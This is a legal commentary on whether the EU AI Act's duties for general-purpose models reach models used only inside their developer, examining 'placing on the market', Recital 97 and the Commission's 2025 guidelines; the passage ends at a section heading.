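# Does the EU AI Act cover general-purpose AI models that are never released? "Placing on the market" and the exclusions for internal use and research

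## What the Act asks of model developers, and why the moment of release matters

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of the rules concern finished AI products, from recruitment software to chatbots. One chapter, which the European Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) added to the original 2021 proposal, concerns the companies that develop the large models behind these products. Their duties depend on the moment when a company "places" a model "on the market". No article deals expressly with a company that uses its own model but never places it on the market.

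Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of the computation used in training). It sells no access and publishes nothing, but its own staff, some of them in a Dublin office, use the model every day to write code and to design and test the next model. If the company had released the model, the Act's strictest duties for models would apply. No court has ruled on whether the company must still give the EU a risk assessment, an incident report, or even notice that the model exists. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of legal commentary, treats the question as open.

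### Models, systems and the duties at stake

In the Act, a model is the trained network itself. To make it usable, someone has to add further components, such as a user interface, and the result is an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. In the example, the coding tool that a programmer in Dublin opens is a system containing the model that produces the code. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its FAQ that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

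A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission considers models that generate language, or images or video from text, to be general-purpose if their training used more than 10^23 FLOP of compute.

Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The definition, printed beside the article on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities" and to a significant effect on the Union market, due to the models' reach or to actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because this is hard to measure in advance, Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model below the threshold can also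 qualify if its impact is equivalent. The European Commission describes the threshold as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. It estimates that such a training run costs tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies develop these models. A model's training compute is the same whether or not the company ever releases it.

The Act uses "provider" for a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a table by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists providers' duties. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models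 are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity. Providers must also notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

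Some of these duties make little sense for an unreleased model, since a company without customers has nobody to give integration instructions to. The duties in Article 55 are relevant even before release. A thief can copy the network from a company's servers before release as well as after, and Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's development and use as well as from its placing on the market. If the Act does not cover the model in the Dublin example, the protections in Article 55 do not apply to it.

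### Two triggers for systems, one for models

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market or putting into service AI systems" and to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". This is the current wording as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text.

The Act applies to AI systems when they are placed on the market or put into service, but to general-purpose AI models only when they are placed on the market. Placing on the market means the first supply on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Putting into service also covers a company that supplies a system to itself, because Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union". If the Act also applied to models when they are put into service, it would be much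 easier to determine whether it covers models used only internally.

The omission looks deliberate. Article 1(2) lists rules on placing on the market, putting into service and use for AI systems, but only rules on placing on the market for general-purpose models. The definition of "provider" in Article 3(3) follows the same pattern, and Article 3(11) defines putting into service for systems alone. However, two exclusions in Article 2, for research and for testing before release, use "put into service" for both models and systems. This language is loose, and it is weak evidence that putting a model into service also triggers the Act's obligations, since both the scope clause and the definition of "provider" leave that out.

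On Pistillo's reading of Article 2(1)(a), the Act could well apply to the Dublin coding tool, because it is a system that the company has supplied for its own use in the Union. But this achieves very little. As the European Commission explains, the Act's requirements for systems cover prohibited practices, high-risk uses and certain cases where people need to know that they are dealing with AI. All other systems carry practically no obligations, and the Commission put their share at 85% when it drafted its proposal. A tool that helps programmers write code probably belongs in this group. The answer could change if the company used the same model to screen job applicants, because employment is one of the areas in which the Act regulates high-risk systems. The company would then have to meet the duties for recruitment software. Those duties would not require it to test whether the model can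 help someone build a weapon, because that kind of duty applies to the model, not the system.

Recital 97, which is outside the Act's articles, may fill the gap. Under it, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. How far a recital can support such a rule is a separate question.

### Internal use before release, and instead of it

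Researchers usually use the term "internal deployment", which Pistillo defines as a developer making a model or system available for use within its own organisation. It can be a stage before release or last for the model's whole life. It can cover anything from a legal department's drafting assistant to agents that run large parts of the company's work with little supervision.

Temporary internal use before release is now ordinary practice at leading developers. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic reported that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff during late-stage training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on", and that it used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 also mentions internal usage of a pre-final version. Pistillo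 collects these cases from the companies' own reports, which makes them good evidence that internal use happens, but they are poor evidence of how much there is, since all of these models were eventually released. Models that are never released are harder to document.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimated in 2026 that the leading developers' internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. Even a lead of that size matters because the Act's duties depend on release, and the strongest models at any moment are likely to be ones no outsider can use.

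How developers use these models internally also matters. Anthropic has stated that it uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones. OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) it reported that it had met the first goal. Pistillo summarises the worry as a feedback loop in which AI systems play a growing part in designing their successors, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand, audit or control the resulting systems. A developer could run this whole loop with models that it never sells.

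European regulators know about the concern. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply, lists the capability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. The AI Act's articles contain no comparable wording, so lawyers have to argue from the definition of placing on the market.

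### The dates, and what the 2026 amendments changed

The duties arrived in steps, which the Commission sets out on the page that accompanies its guidelines, the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

- From 2 August 2025, providers that place a general-purpose model on the market must comply with the duties.
- From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce them, including with fines.
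- By 2 August 2027, providers must also comply for models that they placed on the market before 2 August 2025.

For the first year, providers had legal duties but the Commission could not fine them, and it expected them to work informally with the AI Office's technical staff. That period has ended, and Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported the change the day it happened.

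The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Articles 113(b) and 111(3) as the legal basis for the start date and for the treatment of older models. Both the duties and the extra time for older models depend on a model being placed on the market. If internal use can amount to placing on the market, a model that its developer finished in 2024 and has only used internally counts as an older model, and the developer has until August 2027 to comply. If it cannot, no deadline applies, and the duties would begin only if the developer released the model.

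Parliament and Council amended the Act in the summer of 2026, only days before enforcement began. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), goes by the name Digital Omnibus on AI. It dates from 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. Its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For unreleased models it changes almost nothing:

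- In Article 2, it rewrites the paragraphs on products under sectoral safety law and on data protection, and adds one on high-risk systems that other EU law already regulates. The scope clause in Article 2(1)(a) and the exclusions for research and testing stay as they were.
- In Article 3, it redrafts the definition of "safety component" and adds definitions of small and mid-sized companies. The definitions of placing on the market, putting into service and general-purpose model are untouched.
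- In the chapter on general-purpose models, it amends only Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

The amending law also leaves Articles 53 and 55 and the dates for models as they were in 2024. Its failure to address internal deployment probably doesn't mean much. By 2026 researchers had written about the subject for more than a year, and the legislators could have settled the matter in a sentence. But they were amending the Act to make it easier to implement, above all for high-risk systems, and the law's recitals mention only "targeted amendments". The omission is as consistent with a belief that the Act already covers internal use as with a decision to exclude it.

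Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises most systems that run on a model from the same provider or corporate group, and its powers extend to a company that both provides and uses such a system. If the Dublin coding tool falls under the Act, the AI Office would therefore normally supervise the company, rather than an Irish authority.

### Which texts bind

The passages that bear most directly on internal use are in the Act's recitals, the numbered reasons printed before the articles. Recitals explain what the legislators meant, but only the articles and annexes of an EU regulation contain binding rules. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. It added in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the actual provisions of an act, and in *Deutsches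 Milch-Kontor* (2005) that a recital cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to an article's wording.

The European Commission's statements rank below the recitals. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose models (the 2025 guidelines). The Commission says they are not legally binding but reflect its interpretation of the Act and will guide enforcement. They matter to a company deciding what to do next month because the Commission is the body that can open a case against it. A company that disagrees can take the dispute to the Court of Justice, which alone interprets the Act with final authority and may read it differently. Scholarly commentary has no official authority, so its influence depends on how persuasive its arguments are.

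This ranking limits the effect of Recital 97. In the text reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, one sentence lifts the duties for some purely internal uses, but a later one states that the relevant duties "should always" apply to models with systemic risk. On its face, "always" covers the company with the Dublin office. But if Article 2(1)(a) plainly leaves out a model that its developer never supplied to anyone else, the recital cannot bring that model back within the Act under *Casa Fleischhandels* and *Nilsson*. The recital can support coverage only if "placing on the market" has more than one plausible meaning and one of those meanings fits a company whose only users are its own employees.

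## The legal test for "placing on the market"

The Act defines "placing on the market" in two steps. Under Article 3(9), a company places a model on the Union market when it first makes the model available there. Under Article 3(10), making a model available means its "supply" for "distribution or use on the Union market" as part of "a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it.

This wording comes from older EU product law, which covers goods such as toys and machinery. The Commission explains it in the Blue Guide, whose current edition appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). The guide is not binding, but market surveillance authorities rely on it heavily, according to *The New Blue* (2022), the law firm Cooley's summary of the changes in that edition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*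 (2025) also refer developers to it for the meaning of placing on the market. The guide is therefore the obvious place to start, although the Commission wrote it mainly for physical goods and finished it two years before the Act.

### The elements of the definition

The word "first" applies differently to models than to goods. Under the Blue Guide, each individual item is placed on the market separately when it is first made available. If a manufacturer sells one toaster in 2024 and an identical one in 2026, the second has to meet the rules of 2026. This approach makes little sense for a model, since a single trained network can serve millions of users. The European Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development and use, so it can be first made available only once. If internal use counted, that would usually happen before the public launch. The launch some months later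 would only be a further making available, and the developer's duties would begin when its own staff got access to the model, not when customers did.

The Blue Guide also requires that manufacture be complete. Ordering an unbuilt machine does not place it on the market, and neither does handing over pre-production units for testing. It is hard to say when a model's manufacture ends. Anthropic's staff used a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, and a developer could call such a snapshot a pre-production unit. That argument gets weaker the longer employees rely on the snapshot for ordinary work rather than testing.

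"Supply" is the difficult element, and the Act does not define it. Under the Blue Guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement "between two or more legal or natural persons" to transfer "ownership, possession or any other right" in it. The product does not have to be physically handed over, and the transfer can be a loan or a gift as well as a sale. An advertising campaign can also count if the product already exists and the campaign could lead to actual supply. Finished goods in the manufacturer's own stock are not yet on the market, and a trained model that sits unused on its developer's servers is in much the same position.

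"Use" causes fewer problems. The Blue Guide ties it to the manufacturer's intended purpose, which is usually the end use. If a company builds a coding model for its own programmers and they write code with it, they are using it as the company intended. Pistillo adds that, under the Commission's separate guidelines on prohibited practices, "use" of an AI system should be understood "in a broad manner".

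The commercial element also seems easy to meet. The Blue Guide defines commercial activity as "providing goods in a business related context". Even a non-profit organisation can do this, depending on how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the organisation's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count. An AI company that lets its programmers use a model is clearly acting in a business context, even though the programmers pay nothing. But "providing goods" suggests that somebody else receives them, which leads back to the question of supply.

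The remaining element is "on the Union market". Under the Blue Guide, the test for online sales is whether the seller targets users in the EU, judged by factors such as where it delivers, which languages it uses and how customers can pay. It is not enough that people in the EU can open the website. These criteria help little when a company's only users are its own employees. The employees in Dublin are in the Union, but it is less clear that they are part of its market.

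Article 3(11), on putting AI systems into service, refers to own use "in the Union", while Article 3(10) refers to use "on the Union market". Pistillo notes that this difference may support doubts that internal use can count as placing on the market. On this view, a model that never leaves its developer is used in the Union but not on the Union market.

The contrast deserves only limited weight, because "on the Union market" is a stock phrase that the legislators took from earlier product laws and probably did not choose with a developer's own use in mind. In the Blue Guide, the Commission even applies the phrase to computers that a manufacturer gives to its own employees.

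### The narrow reading: a company cannot supply itself

On the narrow reading, supply requires a supplier and a recipient who are different persons. The company in the Dublin example keeps the model on its own servers, and its programmers work with the model on the company's behalf and acquire no rights in it. The company has not transferred the model to anyone, so it has not supplied it and therefore has not placed it on the market.

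The Blue Guide supports this reading. It says that placing on the market requires an offer or agreement between at least two persons, and its list of situations in which no placing on the market occurs begins with a product "manufactured for one's own use". The Commission makes an exception for laws that cover products made for own use, such as the directives on machinery, measuring instruments, civil explosives and equipment for explosive atmospheres.

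The AI Act covers a company's own use of AI systems, because the definition of "putting into service" includes own use. No article extends the Act to own use of models. On this basis alone, a lawyer for the Dublin company could make a decent case that the Act does not cover its unreleased model.

The narrow reading has two problems, however. The first is that Article 3(11) of the Act uses the word "supply" even when a company puts a system into service for its own use, so a company can supply something to itself. If "supply" has the same meaning in Article 3(10), the narrow reading cannot rest on that word alone. It has to rest on the legislators having mentioned own use in Article 3(11) but not in Article 3(10). That is still a good argument, but it depends on an omission.

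The second problem is an example that the Commission added to the Blue Guide in 2022. A manufacturer of personal computers in the EU gives some of them to its employees to use. The Commission concludes that the manufacturer has "supplied [them] for use on the Union market" and has thus placed them on the market. As Cooley pointed out at the time, this appears to conflict with the long-standing exclusion for own use, which the Commission kept in the same edition.

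One way to reconcile the two passages is to look at why the manufacturer built the computers. It made them to sell and then gave a few to its staff, so it did not manufacture them for its own use. By that logic, internal use before a planned release, such as OpenAI's use of GPT-4 before launch, would count as placing on the market. Internal use of a model that its developer never meant to release would not count, because the model would resemble a product made for own use. This result is awkward because the duties would depend on a company's plans, which are easy to change and hard to prove.

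The employees in the example may instead have received the computers for themselves, as a benefit or at a discount. The example would then describe an ordinary transfer to private individuals and have no bearing on tools that people use at work. The Commission's one-line description fits either version. Elsewhere in the Blue Guide, where an employer puts a product into service for its employees, the Commission treats their first use as "putting into service", a concept that the Act does not apply to models.

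It would be odd to let this example override the main text, since the Commission itself calls the examples "completely hypothetical". But it shows that the Commission does not always regard a company's employees as simply part of the company, and a lawyer arguing for coverage would cite it.

### The broad reading: use in the provider's own business

Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests a much wider interpretation. On this reading, a developer places a model on the market when it makes the model available for use in a business context in the Union, "including for use in the business of the provider itself". The argument runs as follows:

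1. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws define making available in terms of supply, so the two can be treated as equivalent.
2. "Use" is a broad term, and nothing in the definition limits it to use by outsiders.
3. A "commercial activity" only requires a business context. A company can use goods in its business without selling them, for instance to work more efficiently and become more competitive.
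4. Supply can be free of charge, so it doesn't matter that employees pay nothing.

If all four steps hold, a developer that gives its Dublin staff access to a model has placed that model on the market.

For the third step, Pistillo relies on the Blue Guide's definition of commercial activity and on Regulation (EU) 2023/1115 on products linked to deforestation. Article 2(19) of that regulation defines "in the course of a commercial activity" to include use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". Pistillo also cites the 2025 guidelines, in which the Commission lists certain internal processes as examples of placing a model on the market.

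The deforestation regulation supports the broad reading less than it appears to. It shows that EU legislators can regard a company's own use as commercial, but they wrote a special definition to achieve this, which suggests that the ordinary phrase might not have been enough. They included no similar definition in the AI Act, adopted a year later. More importantly, the definition only covers what makes an activity commercial. Article 3(10) still requires a supply in the course of that activity, so anyone defending the broad reading has to show by other means that a developer can supply itself.

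The wording of Article 3(11) is probably the best basis for a broad reading of "placing on the market", but relying on it creates a further problem, as Pistillo concedes. If placing on the market includes use in the provider's own business, it covers nearly everything that putting into service covers. Putting into service would differ only in also applying outside a business context, for example when a ministry builds a tool for its own officials. The legislators presumably intended a larger difference when they gave AI systems two triggers. The result would be even stranger for models, because the broad reading would restore putting into service as a trigger after the legislators had left it out. Pistillo accepts that courts may reject the reading for this reason. He also doubts that it fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and he finds the argument from models built into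 a developer's own systems more persuasive.

Andrš (2026) is less hesitant about the outcome, and warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. That advice is sensible, but it does not depend on the broad reading, because recital 97 gives other grounds for the same conclusion.

Based on the articles alone, the narrow reading is better, because it fits the ordinary meaning of the words and explains why the Act has two triggers for systems. But the broad reading only has to be plausible enough for recital 97 to clarify Article 3(10) without contradicting it. It probably is, given the example of the employees' computers and Article 3(11), which allows a company to supply a system for its own use.

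### The ordinary release routes

For models that outsiders can use, there is much less to argue about. Recital 97 names software libraries, application programming interfaces (APIs), direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that runs on someone else's servers. In section 3.1.2 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission extends the list to eight routes by which a model reaches outside users, and adds internal processes as a ninth item. The eight routes differ in what the user receives:

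| Route | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Software library or package | A copy of the model |
| Download from a public repository | A copy of the model |
| Physical copy | A copy of the model |
| Copy on the customer's own infrastructure | A copy of the model |
| API | Remote access to the model |
| Cloud computing service | Remote access to the model |
| Chatbot on a website | A finished system that contains the model |
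| Mobile app from an app store | A finished system that contains the model |

Only the first four look like a transfer of goods. An API customer never possesses the model and can only send it requests. This is hard to reconcile with the Blue Guide, which requires a transfer of "ownership, possession or any other property right" for a product to be placed on the market, since an API subscription is hardly a property right. Yet recital 97 expressly includes APIs, so the legislators must have considered access sufficient for models.

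This gives some support to the broad reading. The programmers in Dublin have the same kind of access as a customer who pays for an API, and may send their requests to the same servers. If access is enough for a supply, the two cases differ only in that the customer belongs to another organisation. On the narrow reading, that difference is decisive. The Commission's eight examples are consistent with the narrow reading, since each leads to somebody outside the developer, but they don't prove it, because a list of examples need not be complete. The Commission also says that the examples require a case-by-case assessment.

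Whether a model has been placed on the market doesn't depend on how many people can use it. A developer that copies its model onto one customer's servers in the EU has placed it on the market, even if nobody else ever gets access. The European Commission takes the same view when a developer supplies its model on the Union market to a single company, which then builds it into its own product. In the Blue Guide, selling one X-ray machine to one Dutch hospital counts as placing it on the market.

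### A preview for selected customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had far-reaching hacking capabilities, but it did not launch the model publicly. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Anthropic gave a preview version to a small group of mainly US companies so they could fix software vulnerabilities before a wider release. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing.

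Whether the model was on the Union market was an open question. The Commission was examining the implications under EU law, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, found it unclear whether the EU had any authority over the model and added that Anthropic could probably invoke the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model is placed on the market.

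The small number of recipients would not have helped Anthropic argue that it had not placed the model on the market. If one of them had been a company in the EU, giving it the model would have been a supply between two legal persons in a business context, regardless of whether Anthropic charged for it or called it a preview. Anthropic's better argument was that the recipients were mainly American.

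The argument from testing depends on what the recipients did with the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes Project Glasswing as a way for key organisations to test the model's capabilities, while The Parliament Magazine describes it as a way to repair software. A company that reports back to Anthropic on how well the model works is helping to validate a product, whereas one that uses the model to find and fix flaws in its own code is using it for its intended purpose. Providing the preview to an EU customer that used it in the second way would very likely count as placing the model on the market.

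### Access for an outside safety tester

Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that Anthropic would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join the programme. By September, ENISA had access to a version called Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Several elements of the definition are present. Anthropic and ENISA are separate legal persons, ENISA is an EU body, and Anthropic presumably acts in a business context even when it works with a public agency. But the model may not be supplied for use. In the Blue Guide, use refers to the product's intended purpose, and a tester who tries to make a model misbehave is doing something else. If the developer is still working on the model, the exclusion for pre-production units that a manufacturer transfers for testing also suggests that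 the model has not been placed on the market.

Both arguments hold only if the tester does nothing except test the model. If ENISA also used Mythos to find weaknesses in the EU institutions' software, it would be an ordinary user. By September, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to a limited number of approved organisations, so it would be hard to describe the model as still being produced.

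Treating pure testing as a placing on the market would also have a practical drawback. A developer could postpone its duties by refusing access to outside testers, whereas a safety law should encourage developers to grant that access.

Under the Blue Guide, a company does not place a product on the market by operating it under controlled conditions at a trade fair or demonstration, with expert operators and limited contact with the public. This exclusion covers a developer whose own staff show a model on stage, but not one that gives everyone in the audience a login to use afterwards.

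### Transfer to a subsidiary

The Dublin example has so far assumed that the programmers work for the company that developed the model. They might instead work for the Irish subsidiary of an American developer. Because a parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons, there are two parties and an agreement if the parent gives the subsidiary access to the model, and the subsidiary uses the model for business in the Union. The narrow reading's main objection, that nobody can supply themselves, then no longer applies.

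The Blue Guide confirms that a product can be placed on the market even when the supplier and recipient have the same owner. In one example, a toy manufacturer sends a toy to its own distribution branch. The Commission treats that as the moment of placing on the market, "even if the distributor belongs to the manufacturer". If the branch is not a separate legal person, the example conflicts with the Commission's requirement that there be two persons. But the toy was on its way to customers, so the example does not show that the result would be the same if the goods never left the group.

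A developer would reply that the group is one business, so the subsidiary's work with the model is the group's own use. Article 75(1) is some evidence against this. Since the 2026 amendments, it has mentioned companies in the same group separately from the provider, which suggests that "provider" normally means a single legal person. But that provision concerns the supervision of AI systems, and the legislators may not have thought about its effect on models.

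On the narrow reading, whether the Act applies depends heavily on corporate structure. A developer with a branch in Dublin could stay outside the Act while a competitor with an Irish subsidiary might fall within it, even if both use equally capable models for the same work. A court that wanted to avoid this could treat the whole group as one provider or accept that a company's own staff can be recipients. On the current wording, a developer that shares its model with an EU subsidiary takes a greater legal risk than one that keeps it within a single company.

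## Internal processes: when a developer's own use counts

Under the Act's articles alone, a company that never lets anyone else use its model has probably not placed it on the market. Recital 97 makes this less certain because it exempts only some of a developer's own uses. The Commission has since concluded that the other uses count as placing the model on the market. If the Commission is right, the Dublin company's duties depend on what its employees do with the model.

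### Three conditions for the exemption

The internal-process rule is a single sentence in the AI Act's *Recital 97*. It concerns a company's "own model", and under it the model duties "should in any case not apply" if three conditions hold:

1. The company uses the model for "purely internal processes".
2. These processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties.
3. The use does not affect the rights of natural persons, meaning individual people rather than companies.

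All three conditions must hold, because the word "and" joins them. Suppose the company's lawyers use the model to summarise old supplier contracts. No outsider sees the summaries, customers wouldn't notice if they stopped, and nobody's rights are affected, so the exemption applies. If managers also use the model to decide which employees to dismiss, the third condition fails and the exemption no longer applies, even though this use is just as internal and no more essential to any product.

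In that case the company probably loses the exemption for the whole model, not just for its use in dismissals. The duties apply to the model itself, and a company can't assess the systemic risks of one use without assessing the model as a whole. This makes the exemption hard to keep when thousands of employees can use a general-purpose model for any task, because their employer has to know what they do with it and prevent any use that would end the exemption.

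However, the sentence doesn't cover what happens when a condition isn't met. The company then can't rely on the exemption, but it may still have no duties, because it may never have placed the model on the market.

### How the Commission reversed the sentence

In section 3.1.2 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission fills this gap. The last of its nine examples of placing on the market is a model that a company uses for certain internal processes. The wording follows the recital closely, but with several changes:

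| | Recital 97 | The 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | The model duties do not apply | The model counts as placed on the market |
| Model | The company's own | Any general-purpose model |
| Processes | "Purely internal" | "Internal" |
| Link to products and services | The processes are not essential | The processes are essential |
| Effect on rights | None | An effect on people's rights "in the Union" |
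| How the last two rows combine | Both must hold | Either is enough |

The change from "and" to "or" correctly describes when a company loses the exemption, since an exemption that requires two things no longer applies once one of them is missing. But under the recital, a company that meets all the conditions has no duties, and this does not imply that a company that fails one of them does have duties.

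Still, conclusions of this kind are common and often right. If a railway announces that children under six travel free, a family will buy a ticket for a seven-year-old, because the announcement would be pointless if older children also travelled free. The same argument supports the Commission. If internal use were always outside the Act, the legislators would have had no reason to exempt only internal use that is inessential and harmless.

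The sentence excluding some internal processes would be redundant if the Act covered no internal use, so whoever wrote it thought the Act covered some. That doesn't show that they were right. No article makes internal use trigger the model duties, and none mentions internal processes. Articles 53 and 55 bind providers, and a company becomes the provider of a model only by placing it on the market.

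The sentence may also have been meant only as an exception to the integration rule, which it directly follows. That rule treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts a system containing it into service, and the words "in any case" may simply mean that harmless internal tools are exempt. The sentence would then have an effect even if internal use alone never counted as placing a model on the market.

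The exemption also has a problem, because it appears in a recital but not in the articles. If the broad reading is right and every use of a model in its developer's business places it on the market, Articles 53 and 55 would apply even to the model that summarises old contracts. Under *Nilsson*, the recital could not override them. Pistillo raises the same objection against recital 109, which seems to exempt research models more generously than Article 2(6) does. The most recent judgment he cites in support is *Secab*, from 2026.

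Both problems become smaller if the sentence merely explains the words "use on the Union market" in Article 3(10). On this view, "essential" marks the point at which internal use becomes use on the market. If customers would get no product without a model's work, the model is at least indirectly in use on the market, whereas a model that summarises old contracts has little to do with any market.

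This is probably the best legal basis for the Commission's example, but it still doesn't explain how a company can supply itself, or why an effect on people's rights should matter. A company that screens job applicants with its model affects their rights, but it is no closer to supplying the model to a market than the company that uses its model to summarize contracts.

The Commission says all nine examples should be read in line with Articles 3(9) and 3(10) and the Blue Guide, which has a separate exclusion for own use. A developer could therefore accept the guidelines in full and still argue that the ninth example does not fit its case.

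The example also supports the broad reading less than Pistillo suggests. The Commission counts internal processes only if they are essential or affect people's rights, and neither condition would matter on the broad reading. The example better fits a middle position, in which only some internal use counts.

The Commission has made a reasonable guess at what the legislators wanted, but a court could reject it on a plausible reading of the text. Until one does, the AI Office will probably treat a company whose internal use fits the example as a provider.

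### Where the wording came from

The sentence was in the draft Act by 26 January 2024 at the latest, when the Council's presidency sent the member states' ambassadors the negotiated draft in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text* (2024). It appears there in a recital then numbered 60a, and only one verb differs from the final version, which refers to the obligations "laid down" for models rather than those "foreseen" for them.

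Parliament and Council had settled the political issues in their last round of negotiations, from 6 to 8 December 2023. In January 2024 they did further technical work to align the recitals with the agreed articles. The sentence may come from that work or from an earlier draft. If it comes from January, its drafters were supposed to explain the articles, not add to them. That would fit the view that the sentence interprets "placing on the market" and make it harder to read as a new trigger.

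The presidency's cover note also summarises the deal on general-purpose models. The summary covers the documentation duties, the extra duties for systemic risk, the compute threshold and copyright, but not internal use. Summaries are incomplete, but if the negotiators had knowingly decided to regulate models that nobody outside the developer can use, the presidency would probably have mentioned it to the ambassadors.

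The Commission's example is more recent. In April 2025 the AI Office published a first outline of the guidelines for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The outline quoted the internal-process rule in full and listed nine examples of placing on the market, none of which involved internal processes. The ninth was a model that a provider builds into its own products or services and makes available on the market.

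By July the Commission had removed that example and added the one on internal processes to the end of the list. The final guidelines have a separate section on models inside systems, which explains the removal. The Commission gives no reason in the guidelines for the addition. The idea could have come from the comments it received until 22 May, from the member states, which were shown a revised version on 30 June, or from its own staff. The example was not in the April document, so the companies and researchers who answered the consultation could not object to it.

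The Commission has stood by the example since then. Its FAQ, as it read in April 2026, repeats that internal processes count if they are essential for a product or service or affect people's rights in the Union, again without defining "essential". Pistillo, writing in May 2026, cites the guidelines under a later document number than the July text, and that version still contains the example. In May 2026, the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still carried the original date of 18 July 2025. Lawyers have passed the example on to clients unchanged. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), for instance, lists it beside downloads and APIs without comment.

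### Which processes are essential

Neither the Act nor the guidelines define "essential". In ordinary English it means more than useful, so a process that only saves a company money would not qualify. A court would also compare the other language versions of the recital, which have equal authority.

In both texts, "essential" describes the process, not the model. If a company uses an unreleased model to write the code for its product, it therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that its programmers could write the code by hand. Customers would get no product without the code, so writing it is essential whether a model or a programmer does it.

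Taken literally, this covers too much. A company needs payroll to keep selling its products, but nobody would say that using a model for payroll places it on the market. The process has to be more closely linked to the product. A workable test would be whether stopping the process would directly cause customers to lose the product or get a noticeably different one. This test is not in any official text, but it gives sensible answers in most cases.

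*Writing product code.* Suppose the Dublin company also sells an app that runs on an older model, and its programmers use the unreleased model to write the app's code. This use is very likely essential to providing the app. It may not be "purely internal" either, because the model's output reaches customers. If the programmers use the model only to write an internal tool for booking meeting rooms, the company keeps the exemption. Uses between these two are harder to classify, such as having the model review human-written code. If the company doesn't ship any code without that review, the review is part of making the product.

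A developer can use its strongest model, which it never releases, to write millions of worked examples, and then train a smaller, cheaper model on them for sale. There is a strong case that the Act covers the unreleased model, because making a product is normally essential to providing it, and without the examples the smaller model would be worse or would not exist. The developer could argue that it had finished using the unreleased model before it provided anything to anyone, and that the examples are a raw material like any other. The case for coverage is weaker if the examples were a small part of the training data and the developer could have bought similar ones. Whether the smaller model legally counts as a version of the larger one is a separate question, which matters for duties before release.

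A developer might use an unreleased model to monitor a public chatbot, checking what customers type and blocking requests for help with weapons or hacking. If the developer would not run the chatbot without this check, the check is essential to the service on any reading. It happens while the developer provides the service, so timing is not in dispute. It also involves reading people's messages, which affects their privacy. Of the uses discussed here, this one fits the Commission's example most clearly. The result is slightly awkward, because a developer that uses its best model to make its service safer takes on duties it could avoid by using a weaker one.

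In the Commission's example, the product or service doesn't have to involve AI. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it to approve payments would also fit, though few banks train such models.

### Uses that affect people's rights

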